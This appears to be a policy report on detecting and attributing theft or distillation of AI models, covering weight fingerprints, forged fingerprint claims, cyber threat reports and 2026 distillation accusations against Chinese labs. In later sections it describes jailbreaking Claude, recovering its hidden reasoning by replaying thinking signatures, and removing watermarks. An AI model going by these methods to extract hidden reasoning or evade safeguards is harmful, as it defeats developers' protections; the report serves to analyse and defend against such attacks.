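SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Kratsios has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the charge, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so Anthropic can at least check whether they were derived from its own.

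Token-level agreement has a similar weakness. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared models' most likely next tokens and found more agreement within families of models than between them. But a random pair from the same family agreed more than a random pair from different families only about 86% of the time. One of the families was Pythia, whose developers trained models of several sizes separately on the same public text, so agreement between Pythia models, like agreement between the two GPT-2 models, can't come from copied weights.

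Rare errors are more useful for separating theft from distillation if the developer tests subjects that a distiller would have had little reason to ask about, such as minor football clubs or obscure villages. A distiller mostly asks about tasks it wants its model to do well, such as programming and mathematics, while a copy of the weights inherits the original's mistakes on every subject. If the two models share errors only in programming, distillation is the better explanation.

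Timing can occasionally rule out distillation. If a lookalike appears before anyone outside the developer could query the original, the rival can't have distilled it through the API. To confirm this, the developer would have to check which customers and outside testers had early access. A lookalike that appears six months after the original could be the result of theft, distillation or independent training. Low development cost doesn't distinguish theft from distillation either. A US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), reports that distillation also makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

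A rival could also combine theft and distillation by running a stolen copy in private and training a new model on its answers. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the theft, and the evidence would look like ordinary distillation. One possible sign of theft is that the original developer's customer records show far too few queries to explain the resemblance. Another is that the new model imitates the original's private reasoning, which many American developers hide from API users, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. But the report also says that users can sometimes trick a model into revealing this reasoning, and that developers see only part of the traffic when cloud companies also sell access to their models.

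### Models that give another model's name

Chatbots sometimes tell users that they are another company's model. It sounds like a confession, but it is poor evidence of theft.

A language model cannot look up who made it, so the name it gives depends on its training text, and the public web contains a huge number of conversations with ChatGPT. Unless the developer trains the model to give the right name, "ChatGPT" is a fairly likely answer. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, gave roughly this explanation when its Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. When users asked Google's Gemini-Pro in Chinese what it was, it identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin, and Google is unlikely to have stolen Baidu's model.

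Both examples come from *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. The researchers also compared the models' outputs, found clear differences, and attributed the false names to hallucination (models making things up) rather than copying. *Just Ask* (2026) found a similar rate, with 11 of 41 models naming the wrong developer. OpenAI was the most common false answer, and models from France's Mistral and the American non-profit AllenAI were among those that gave wrong names.

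The answers also change from one version to the next. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain think the developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on who made them, but haven't confirmed this. A thief could train a stolen model the same way in an afternoon, so a competently disguised copy would probably give whatever name the thief chose.

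People still use models' answers about their identity as evidence of distillation. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study in which a team led by Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to say it was Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say OpenAI had created it. Cheung argues that this corroborates Bessent's statement that the US government has found American watermarks in many Chinese models. But these answers are weaker evidence than a watermark, which follows a secret rule that its owner can test for. A model can pick up a name from any web page, so the answers are consistent with careless use of web data as well as distillation.

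### Combining the clues

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a suspect model contains its stolen weights. It runs a test that flags 85% of true copies and 5% of innocent models. (These are round numbers, and the black-box tests described earlier mostly do worse.) In 10,000 such cases, the test would flag 425 of the 500 copies and 475 of the 9,500 innocent models. About 47% of the flagged models (425 of 900) would be copies, so even with this fairly good test, a positive result is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

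A second clue helps a lot if it is independent of the first. For example, the developer might search its logs and find an unexplained transfer about the size of the weights. If such a transfer turns up in 20% of thefts and 2% of other cases, it is ten times as likely when the weights were stolen. Among the 900 flagged cases, the developer would find such a transfer for 85 copies and 9 or 10 innocent models, so the chance of theft would rise to about 90%.

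Instead of the transfer, an investigator might find that the suspect repeats a rare factual mistake that appears in 80% of copies and 8% of innocent models. Like the transfer, this is ten times as likely under theft, so the investigator might again report a 90% chance of theft. But the original test may have flagged some innocent models because their developers trained them on the accuser's answers, and that training would have taught them the mistake too. If 40% of the flagged innocent models repeat it, the clue leaves 340 copies and 190 innocent models, and the chance of theft is only 64%. If 80% repeat it, the mistake adds no evidence and the chance stays at 47%.

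Distillation can also make the starting calculation inaccurate. Researchers often measure false alarms on unrelated models, but the companies that a developer suspects are quite likely to have distilled its models. Suppose that 4,000 of the 9,500 innocent models are distilled, and the test flags 30% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 425 stolen copies, 1,200 distilled models and 275 others, so a flagged model would have only a 22% chance of containing stolen weights. Most of the wrongly flagged models would resemble the developer's model because they were distilled from it.

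Evidence from the network and evidence from the model are probably the closest to independent, because different events produce them. They become less independent if investigators search the logs only after a positive model test and interpret every odd transfer in light of that result. It would be better for a separate team to assess the logs without knowing the test result.

### Fingerprints found after the fact

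All of this assumes an honest accuser. A dishonest one could collect questions on which two models happen to agree. Suppose two unrelated models give the same strange answer to one question in a hundred. Someone who puts 10,000 questions to both will find about 100 matches, and can publish the 20 most striking as proof of theft. If the accuser had chosen 20 questions beforehand, the chance of all 20 matching would be one in 10⁴⁰, assuming the matches are independent.

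*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the same trick works on a planted fingerprint. In the paper's scheme, the developer prepares 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each. A secret key determines the order of the questions and which answer to each counts as 0 or 1. The developer edits its model so that its answers encode a registered name in binary, with enough redundancy that the name can be recovered even if some answers are wrong. If an unrelated model's answers were effectively random, the chance that they would encode the name would be about 2 in 10³³.

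But someone who chooses the key after querying a model can make any answers spell any name. If the model answers "Paris" where the name has a 1, the claimant declares that "Paris" means 1. This works on every model, including ones the claimant has no connection to.

The developer can solve this by committing to the secret before releasing the model. It combines the name, the key and a random number into a file, then runs the file through a hash function to produce a short code. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the code or find a different file that produces the same code. The developer deposits the code with a timestamping service. In a dispute, it reveals the original file, and the judge recomputes the code and checks that the timestamp is earlier than the disputed model before querying that model. An accused state would then not have to trust the accuser about when the accuser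 chose the questions.

A dishonest accuser could still deposit many codes and reveal only one that happens to match. In the scheme from *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), a suspect model fails the test if it gives at least two of ten secret answers, which an unrelated model should do about 4.5 times in 100,000. Someone who deposited 22,000 different sets of questions could therefore expect an unrelated model to fail on about one of them by chance. So the public record should also show how many sets each developer has deposited, and preferably how many matches will count as proof.

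A genuine timestamp doesn't stop an accuser from registering test inputs that many independently trained models would match. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this for image-recognition models in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They added faint noise to pictures until their own model mislabelled them, and adjusted the noise so that other, separately trained models made the same mistakes. An accuser could register these pictures before the suspect model existed. The attack worked on Amazon's Rekognition service, which the researchers could only query. Rekognition gave the planted answer for 68 of 100 face images, while the strictest of the matching schemes required 59%. *FIT-Print* (2025) likewise concludes that a timestamp stops claims invented later but not fingerprints that already work on many models.

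The attack may be harder with language models, but a judge should check for it anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge run the secret items on several independently trained models and reject the claim if those models also match. The judge could also write the items. Xiong and colleagues did roughly this in iSeal by leaving the test passages to the registration authority and the judge. In a dispute between the United States and China, models from third countries would be sensible controls, provided nobody had distilled them from the accuser's model.

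### DeepSeek and the later methods

Analysts at the University of Virginia faced many of these difficulties when they assessed DeepSeek in April 2025. They had no way to determine whether DeepSeek had stolen model weights, but thought theft unlikely. They considered distillation likely, mainly because DeepSeek had good reasons to do it and the methods were widely available. They proposed distilling several known models into new ones and looking for language patterns that carried over to the new models. They also had no straightforward way to test whether a company had used stolen development methods, partly because many commercial systems build on published academic research.

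DeepSeek had published its weights, but the American weights needed for a comparison were not public. A developer such as OpenAI can compare DeepSeek's weights with its own, using the tests that Zhu and colleagues or Zhang and Goldstein have since described. No American developer seems to have announced a match, and their public accusations against DeepSeek concern distillation. Finding no match would not rule out that DeepSeek had trained its model on the answers of a stolen copy.

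The Virginia analysts also thought it was probably impossible to know for certain whether a company had trained on another model's outputs, because those outputs are partly random. The randomness seems less of an obstacle now, because a tester can average over many answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a method that adds a secret bias to the original model's answers, much like the statistical watermarks described earlier. A model trained on those answers learns the bias. The tester can calculate the bias from the suspect model's token probabilities if its weights are public, but otherwise has to sample its answers, which takes more work for the same certainty. The trials used an original model of 7 billion parameters and student models of about 3 billion, so they don't show how well the method works on frontier models.

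This kind of mark could help distinguish distillation from theft, because a distilled model inherits the bias that the developer's servers add to answers, while a copy of the weights does not contain it. The developer would have to avoid training its own model on marked answers, or a stolen copy would carry the bias too. Marking also can't help detect distillation from answers that a rival collected before the marking began. Huang and colleagues note that existing methods of detecting distillation often depend on this kind of advance preparation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the suspect's weights and the original model's API, but tests it on image models rather than language models.

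Rivals may learn to remove watermarks. Cheung describes how researchers affiliated with the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University have worked on removing them while keeping the abilities a model learned from its teacher.

### Models that outsiders cannot query

If a state steals a model for its army or its own AI research and never offers it to the public, the only signs outside the developer's network are indirect.

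Running a stolen model takes little equipment. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. At full load the chips might use about 11 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out at a military base. A small research group could therefore hide its copy fairly easily, though serving thousands of users would take far more equipment.

Training is harder to hide, so analysts can look for an organisation that has a very capable model but apparently never had the means to train one. A common estimate of the computation needed is

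C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters the model uses for each token.

The number of parameters a model uses per token can greatly change the estimate. Kimi K3 has 2.7 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). If a model of that size used 50 billion of them per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, could finish in about 26 days. If the model used all 2.7 trillion parameters for every token, the same chips would need almost four years. An analyst who knew only the total size could therefore wrongly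 conclude that an ordinary training run was impossible. The formula also leaves out failed experiments and most later training.

Even a real shortfall has explanations other than theft. The CNAS report lists smuggled chips, rented foreign computers and Chinese-made chips as ways around American export controls, and distillation reduces the computing a developer needs. The Virginia analysts found it hard to infer DeepSeek's hardware from its results. They could have bought the H800 chips that DeepSeek said it used and tried to reproduce its speed, but this would have been slow and expensive. They suggested looking at electricity use, materials and staffing instead, though these clues would help more with detecting a secret training run than a secretly copied model.

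A sudden jump in a state's AI capability suggests theft only if it exceeds what the state could have obtained legally. The CNAS report describes a Chinese psychological warfare unit that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek, an open model that any army can download. A model's pattern of strengths is also weak evidence of how it was made. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because their developers distilled programming skills or because they cared more about programming. CNAS concludes that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without the developers' data. Release timing doesn't help much either, since competing developers often release similar models within weeks of each other.

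Published research may eventually reveal some military use. Cheung found a paper by members of a Chinese army unit who had distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models for summarising code. But Chinese journals typically publish such work one to two years after it is done, and a unit with stolen weights would have good reason not to publish at all.

A hidden model's writing might reveal it sooner. If propaganda or fraudulent emails from a foreign agency read like Claude's work, Anthropic could search its records for the same text. If it found nothing, the agency might have used a stolen copy of Claude, a model like Kimi K3, which AI judges already mistake for Claude, or Claude itself through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the companies that make the models.

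## Security companies' reports as evidence

An AI developer that finds signs of theft will probably call in a security company, which may recognize the intruders from attacks on other victims. Companies such as Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kaspersky publish some of what they learn in threat reports, where they describe an attack and say who they think was responsible. Much of the public evidence about hacking by governments comes from these reports.

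### How a company sees an intrusion

The most detailed evidence comes from incident response, in which a victim hires investigators and gives them its logs and infected machines. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, carried out hundreds of investigations in 13 countries in 2014, according to Weedon's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2015).

Security software on customers' computers covers more computers, but in less detail. It reports suspicious files to the security company, so analysts who identify a new malicious program can check which other customers had it. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), notes that some antivirus products collect data even on harmless files. It suggests that a global company may have better data than a government with a weak intelligence service.

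Companies also scan the internet for the servers that intruders use to control their malware. Such a server may identify itself with an unusual encryption certificate, and a scanner that connects to millions of addresses can find other servers that use the same certificate.

Analysts then group intrusions that seem to be by the same people. Even a custom program seen nowhere else is usually not enough by itself to identify a group, according to Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* lists Comment Crew, Comment Panda and TG-8223 among the other names for the group APT1.

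Linking a group to a state takes more inference, often from the group's targets. Weedon testified that 22 China-based groups had targeted high-end equipment manufacturing and 19 had targeted next-generation information technology, both priorities in China's five-year plan. She concluded that the groups' sponsors probably had formal and informal ways of assigning targets. But a group that steals from many industries will hit some national priorities anyway. Mandiant noted that APT1 had attacked four of China's seven priority industries, but the group had attacked companies in 20 industries altogether. Weedon also said that some groups worked for hire or hacked for their own profit on the side, so a target that fits the plan doesn't show that an official asked for it.

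### The APT1 report

In February 2013, Mandiant reported that the hacking group APT1 had stolen data from 141 organisations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim over ten months, which is more than enough to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical indicators with the report, such as domain names, certificates and the hashes of malicious files.

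The evidence of APT1's location was strong. Over two years, Mandiant recorded the group's operators logging in 1,905 times to the machines they used for attacks. In 97% of these sessions, the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were in China. Separate records of traffic that the group relayed with a tool called HTRAN led to 614 addresses, all but one of them on four networks in Shanghai.

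Mandiant also traced individual operators. In January 2004 someone using the name UglyGorilla asked on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". That October, the same person registered a domain that APT1 later used, and in 2007 he signed a piece of malware with that name. In 2011 hackers leaked the user list of an unrelated website, which showed that UglyGorilla had registered there with the same email address, from one of the Shanghai networks. His account on a programmers' site gave his name as Wang Dong.

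Mandiant tried to identify the organisation behind APT1 by looking for one in that part of Shanghai that could run such a campaign. Unit 61398 of the Chinese army recruited English speakers with computer skills and had a 12-storey building with room for about 2,000 people. Mandiant also found an internal China Telecom memo about giving the unit access to the company's cable channels on special terms because of the importance of national defence. None of these documents mentions an intrusion, so the link between APT1 and the unit was an inference.

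Mandiant noted that 87% of the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language, which would fit a unit full of English speakers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mandiant was an American company and presumably had mostly American customers, so it would have found mostly American victims wherever else APT1 was active. Mandiant acknowledged a similar problem with its timeline, where the apparent growth in attacks might partly reflect the growth of its own business.

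Mandiant also argued that China monitors the internet so closely that it would almost certainly know about APT1. This is plausible, but Mandiant was inferring what officials knew and had no order or message to support it. The Internet Governance Project accepted that an organised unit was working from Pudong, the Shanghai district Mandiant had identified, and thought the unit probably had at least tacit approval. Tacit approval might not amount to "knowingly support" under the 2015 pledge. If APT1 was Unit 61398, however, there is little need to ask whether the state supported it, because an army unit is part of the state.

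China's defence ministry replied that Mandiant's report lacked technical proof and that IP addresses can be stolen. Jeffrey Carr, who ran another American security company, argued that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits or false flags.

The US Justice Department supported Mandiant's main conclusion 15 months later, when it charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking American companies and a trade union. One of them was Wang Dong, whom prosecutors also identified as UglyGorilla. In an article for the Pittsburgh Technology Council, a former FBI agent who says he led the case calls the defendants' group APT1. The indictment alleged that a Chinese state-owned company had hired the unit to build a secret database about the iron and steel industries, including American companies. This allegation is evidence of a commercial purpose, which Mandiant mostly had to infer from the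 targets.

But the indictment is not entirely independent confirmation, because the investigators could read Mandiant's report. None of the five defendants has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

### What outsiders can check

Mandiant wrote that it had used no classified information, so it could publish without exposing a government's informants or intercepts. But it expected Unit 61398 to respond to the publication by changing its methods, which would make the unit harder to track.

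Other companies could search their networks for the malware, and anyone could look up the domain registrations and UglyGorilla's old forum profile. But the indicators mostly link intrusions to each other. The best evidence that the operators worked in Shanghai was the login records, which came from Mandiant's own monitoring and which readers mostly couldn't check. A threat report about a stolen AI model would probably have the same weakness, since the developer would be unlikely to publish the logs.

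### Which attacks get reported

Threat reports are a biased sample of attacks. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay measured part of the bias in *A tale of two cybers*, using 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups and journalists, and 22 made those attacks their main subject.

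This might mean that hackers rarely attack civil society, so the researchers also looked at particular hacking groups. In one phishing campaign by APT28, a Russian military hacking group, civil society made up 36% of the targets, but only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

The companies and the independent centres also accused different states. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named other governments, such as Ethiopia and Mexico, in 11 of 17. The researchers' explanation is that threat reports are largely marketing, and the best advertisement describes a clever attack by a famous adversary on a rich victim. The study acknowledges that the independent centres are biased too, because they look for attacks on civil society. Deibert directs one of these centres,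 Citizen Lab.

An AI developer is rich and famous, so this bias probably wouldn't lead security companies to ignore a Chinese theft of its model. But the developer, as their client, may want to keep the theft quiet. According to Channel Dive, blaming a foreign government can trigger act-of-war exclusions in a victim's cyber insurance.

Bias in security companies' reports matters more if a no-theft pledge also binds the United States. Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, observe that American threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to the US government. Yet a Council on Foreign Relations database that they cite lists 22 operations at least partly sponsored by the United States. If American companies reported no American thefts, that would be almost no evidence that the United States was keeping its promise.

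### Commercial and national interests

The 2015 pledge gave security companies a direct financial interest in whether China was complying. In November 2015 FireEye reported quarterly billings of $210.6 million, below its forecast of $225–230 million, and its shares fell 23% in a day. Its chief executive, Dave DeWalt, partly blamed the agreement between Obama and Xi (Hackett, 2015, *Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Blames Tanking Stock On U.S.-China Hacking Deal*). He also mentioned "growing pains", and one analyst thought the real problem was the company's products and management.

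CrowdStrike had reported continued Chinese intrusions a month earlier, partly, it said, because some customers thought the deal had made them safer. That is a reasonable motive for a warning, but the company also had a commercial interest in giving one, since customers who feel safer buy less protection.

A company that sells protection against Chinese hackers is usually more credible when it says the hackers have become less active, because it is speaking against its own interest. DeWalt's statement is a less clear case because he also needed to explain a bad quarter to investors.

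Security companies also have national ties. Davis and colleagues point out that the CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye, whose chief executive had expressed reservations about publicising American-backed attacks. They also mention accusations that Kaspersky, a Russian company, ignored suspected Russian attacks. These ties affect which reports a company publishes, though they don't make those reports false. Agreement between companies from rival countries is therefore better evidence than agreement between several American companies.

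For the US government, private accusations are both useful and risky. Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, notes that officials can cite a company's findings in talks with another country without seeming aggressive. Companies can also publish faster because they don't have to declassify anything. But a company doesn't bear the diplomatic consequences if it is wrong, and an early accusation can push a government to react in the middle of a negotiation. If the company and the government publish conflicting accounts, the accused state can exploit the confusion. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, credible companies disputed the official attribution to North Korea for weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Romanosky and Boudreaux add that, in the longer term, victims and foreign governments may come to rely on companies and pay less attention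 to the US government.

### A Chinese report on the NSA

Chinese companies and agencies publish accusations too. In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, a school in Xi'an that does military research.

The investigators said they had found 41 hacking tools. Sixteen were identical to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, and 23 others were very similar. Anyone could have used the tools after the leak, but the investigators said the intruders had planted some of them before it. They also reported that 98% of the attacks took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, with none on weekends or American holidays such as Independence Day.

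The US government does not seem to have answered this evidence in public. Dakota Cary of the American security company SentinelOne argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations of this kind rely heavily on leaked American documents and rarely include technical data that others can check. That is a serious weakness compared with Mandiant's 3,000 indicators. But the argument from working hours is the one American prosecutors used against Unit 61398, and it is equally strong when the accuser is Chinese. Even if the accusation is correct, spying on military research would not break a pledge that covers only theft for commercial advantage.

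### Proposals for an independent body

Several groups have proposed an international organisation whose findings would be harder to dismiss as marketing or propaganda. Davis and colleagues suggest a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research institutes. It would take a case only if the victim asked. Members would analyse the evidence separately and then try to agree, publishing majority and minority opinions if they could not. The accused could respond before publication, and the consortium would have no role in punishment.

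The main disagreement is over whether governments should take part. Microsoft, which paid for the RAND study, had proposed a body that included states. Writers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had proposed one too, with a role in enforcement. Davis and colleagues would exclude states because governments might steer the consortium away from their own operations or rely on evidence that they refuse to show. The University of Washington (2017) also proposed a privately funded organisation, after studying 23 existing bodies and investigative processes.

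A consortium that excludes governments would lack their intercepts and informants, as Davis and colleagues admit. It might establish which group stole a model, but it could seldom show what officials had ordered or known. Similarly, in 2016 a coalition of companies led by Novetta linked the Sony attack to the Lazarus group but did not say that North Korea had sponsored it.

Eichensehr argues that an international body should supplement the companies, governments and researchers that now attribute cyberattacks, because public accusations are more likely to achieve their aims when many parties attribute attacks. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, she adds that accusations from private parties are often faster and more detailed than official ones. Relying on many parties seems sensible, since a single body could be wrong or slow, and nobody else would be well placed to correct it.

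A theft of AI models would be especially awkward for the RAND consortium to investigate, because its suggested members include Microsoft and Huawei, which both develop AI. Microsoft is also a possible funder. American developers would have to let the consortium examine their internal logs, and few would agree to that if Huawei's engineers could read them. Excluding Chinese members would remove that objection but give China an easy reason to reject the findings.

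## AI developers' accusations and the US government's 2026 advisory

AI developers also publish accusations, and in 2026 most of these concerned distillation. A developer can collect evidence of distillation without outside investigators, because a rival that wants to train on a model's answers has to send its questions to the developer or to a company that resells the model.

### What a developer can see

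Each request reaches the developer with a prompt, an account, an internet address, a time and metadata from the customer's software, such as the program's name and version. Somebody also has to pay for it. Few outsiders could combine all of this information, because a bank sees only the payment and a reseller sees only its own customers.

Developers can learn little from a single account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about as many as a casual user.

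Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese customers often go through proxy services called "transfer stations". These services open accounts with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards, then resell the access. When Anthropic bans one account, the service opens another.

To find one customer behind many accounts, the developer looks for features that separate customers are unlikely to share. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing, as if one program were dividing its work among them. The prompts are also evidence, because distillers send tens of thousands of variations of the same request, all aimed at one narrow skill.

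A shop that uses Claude to sort its email also sends many similar prompts, so repetition alone is weak evidence of model theft. Repetition is more suspicious when the task is mainly useful for training a model. For example, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers and to grade answers against a marking scheme.

### From a group of accounts to a named laboratory

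Shared cards and addresses may identify only the reseller. According to Lawfare, professors, students, programmers and hobbyists also use transfer stations, sometimes for 70–90% less than the official price. Two strangers who buy from the same service could therefore appear to be one customer. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. It also found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

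Anthropic inferred which laboratory was behind each group of accounts from metadata and other clues. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it used metadata and the servers involved, then compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

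Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions, and other companies had seen the same actors in some of the cases. Anthropic didn't publish the metadata, however. A match would be very good evidence if the software had sent an employee's username, but much weaker if only a job title and city matched. The quick switch to a new model adds little evidence, since any keen customer might do the same.

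Even if the developer is certain that a rival's employee asked the questions, it can't see the rival train a model on the answers unless the rival also uses the developer's model for that work. Some rivals did, which is far better evidence of purpose than a count of requests. The September report describes how SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, had Claude clean up reasoning it had already extracted.

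### Accusations up to February 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80–90% of the work. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to Claude, but the victims could not. Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the addresses, domains or malware hashes that other companies could have searched for, and for barely explaining why it blamed the Chinese state. The September 2026 report includes such indicators for some hacking and fraud cases, but its section on distillation has none.

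OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to The News International, OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways around its restrictions, partly by sending requests through third-party routers that masked their source. Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the memo, says the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically. The report doesn't say how many accounts or requests were involved, or how OpenAI connected the accounts to employees. OpenAI was more cautious about other Chinese companies and university laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that they had used OpenAI's models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. That wording doesn't claim that they had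 built competitors this way.

Google also warned about distillation that month. It described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not name the company responsible.

Anthropic gave much more detail in its report of 23 February. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

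If DeepSeek chose its questions well, 150,000 answers could have made a noticeable difference. That is a tiny amount of text compared with what developers use to train a large model from scratch, but they use much smaller sets of examples in the later stages of training, where they teach a model to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes one such stage with about 800,000 examples.

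### The White House memorandum

On 23 April Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent government departments his memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American AI developers. He based the accusation on unspecified government information. Asia Times quotes him describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, or wording prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions. Kratsios acknowledged that the resulting models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

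The government kept the information secret, so the memorandum added official authority to the accusation but little that an outsider could check. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. The match makes it more likely that American officials relied on Anthropic, though they may have reached the same conclusion independently.

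### Alibaba and the relayed requests

In a letter, Anthropic later accused Alibaba of conducting about 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. The September report gives a figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two counts may cover different periods, or Anthropic may have connected more traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

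Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write this reasoning between text tags, where software could easily collect it. Anthropic concluded that Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen model.

Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude returns a "thinking signature" instead of the full text of its reasoning, and Anthropic's servers use this reference to look up the text if the conversation continues. The two companies saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Altering the earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, and Anthropic has since made this harder for new accounts.

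The same report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as coming from Kimi or DeepSeek. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. But some of those exchanges served ordinary customers, and Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it relayed. Anthropic also attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up earlier answers. The totals therefore measure how much the companies used Claude, and give only an upper limit on how many new examples they collected from it in those periods.

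### The advisory of 8 September

The US government made its most detailed accusation in advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. It names six Chinese companies and, unusually for such a document, lists the American models each allegedly distilled.

| Company | Period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 previews, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | R1 and V3: reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
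| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3: programming, mathematics |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen: programming, customer service, images and characters |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2: reasoning, programming |
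| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | four Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 | Step 4: programming, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning |

The agencies also say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one, and stripped identifying metadata from requests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies counted thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, far more than they thought legitimate use would need. The agencies recommend that American companies compare records with each other and with cloud providers, since each sees only part of a campaign. They also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers.

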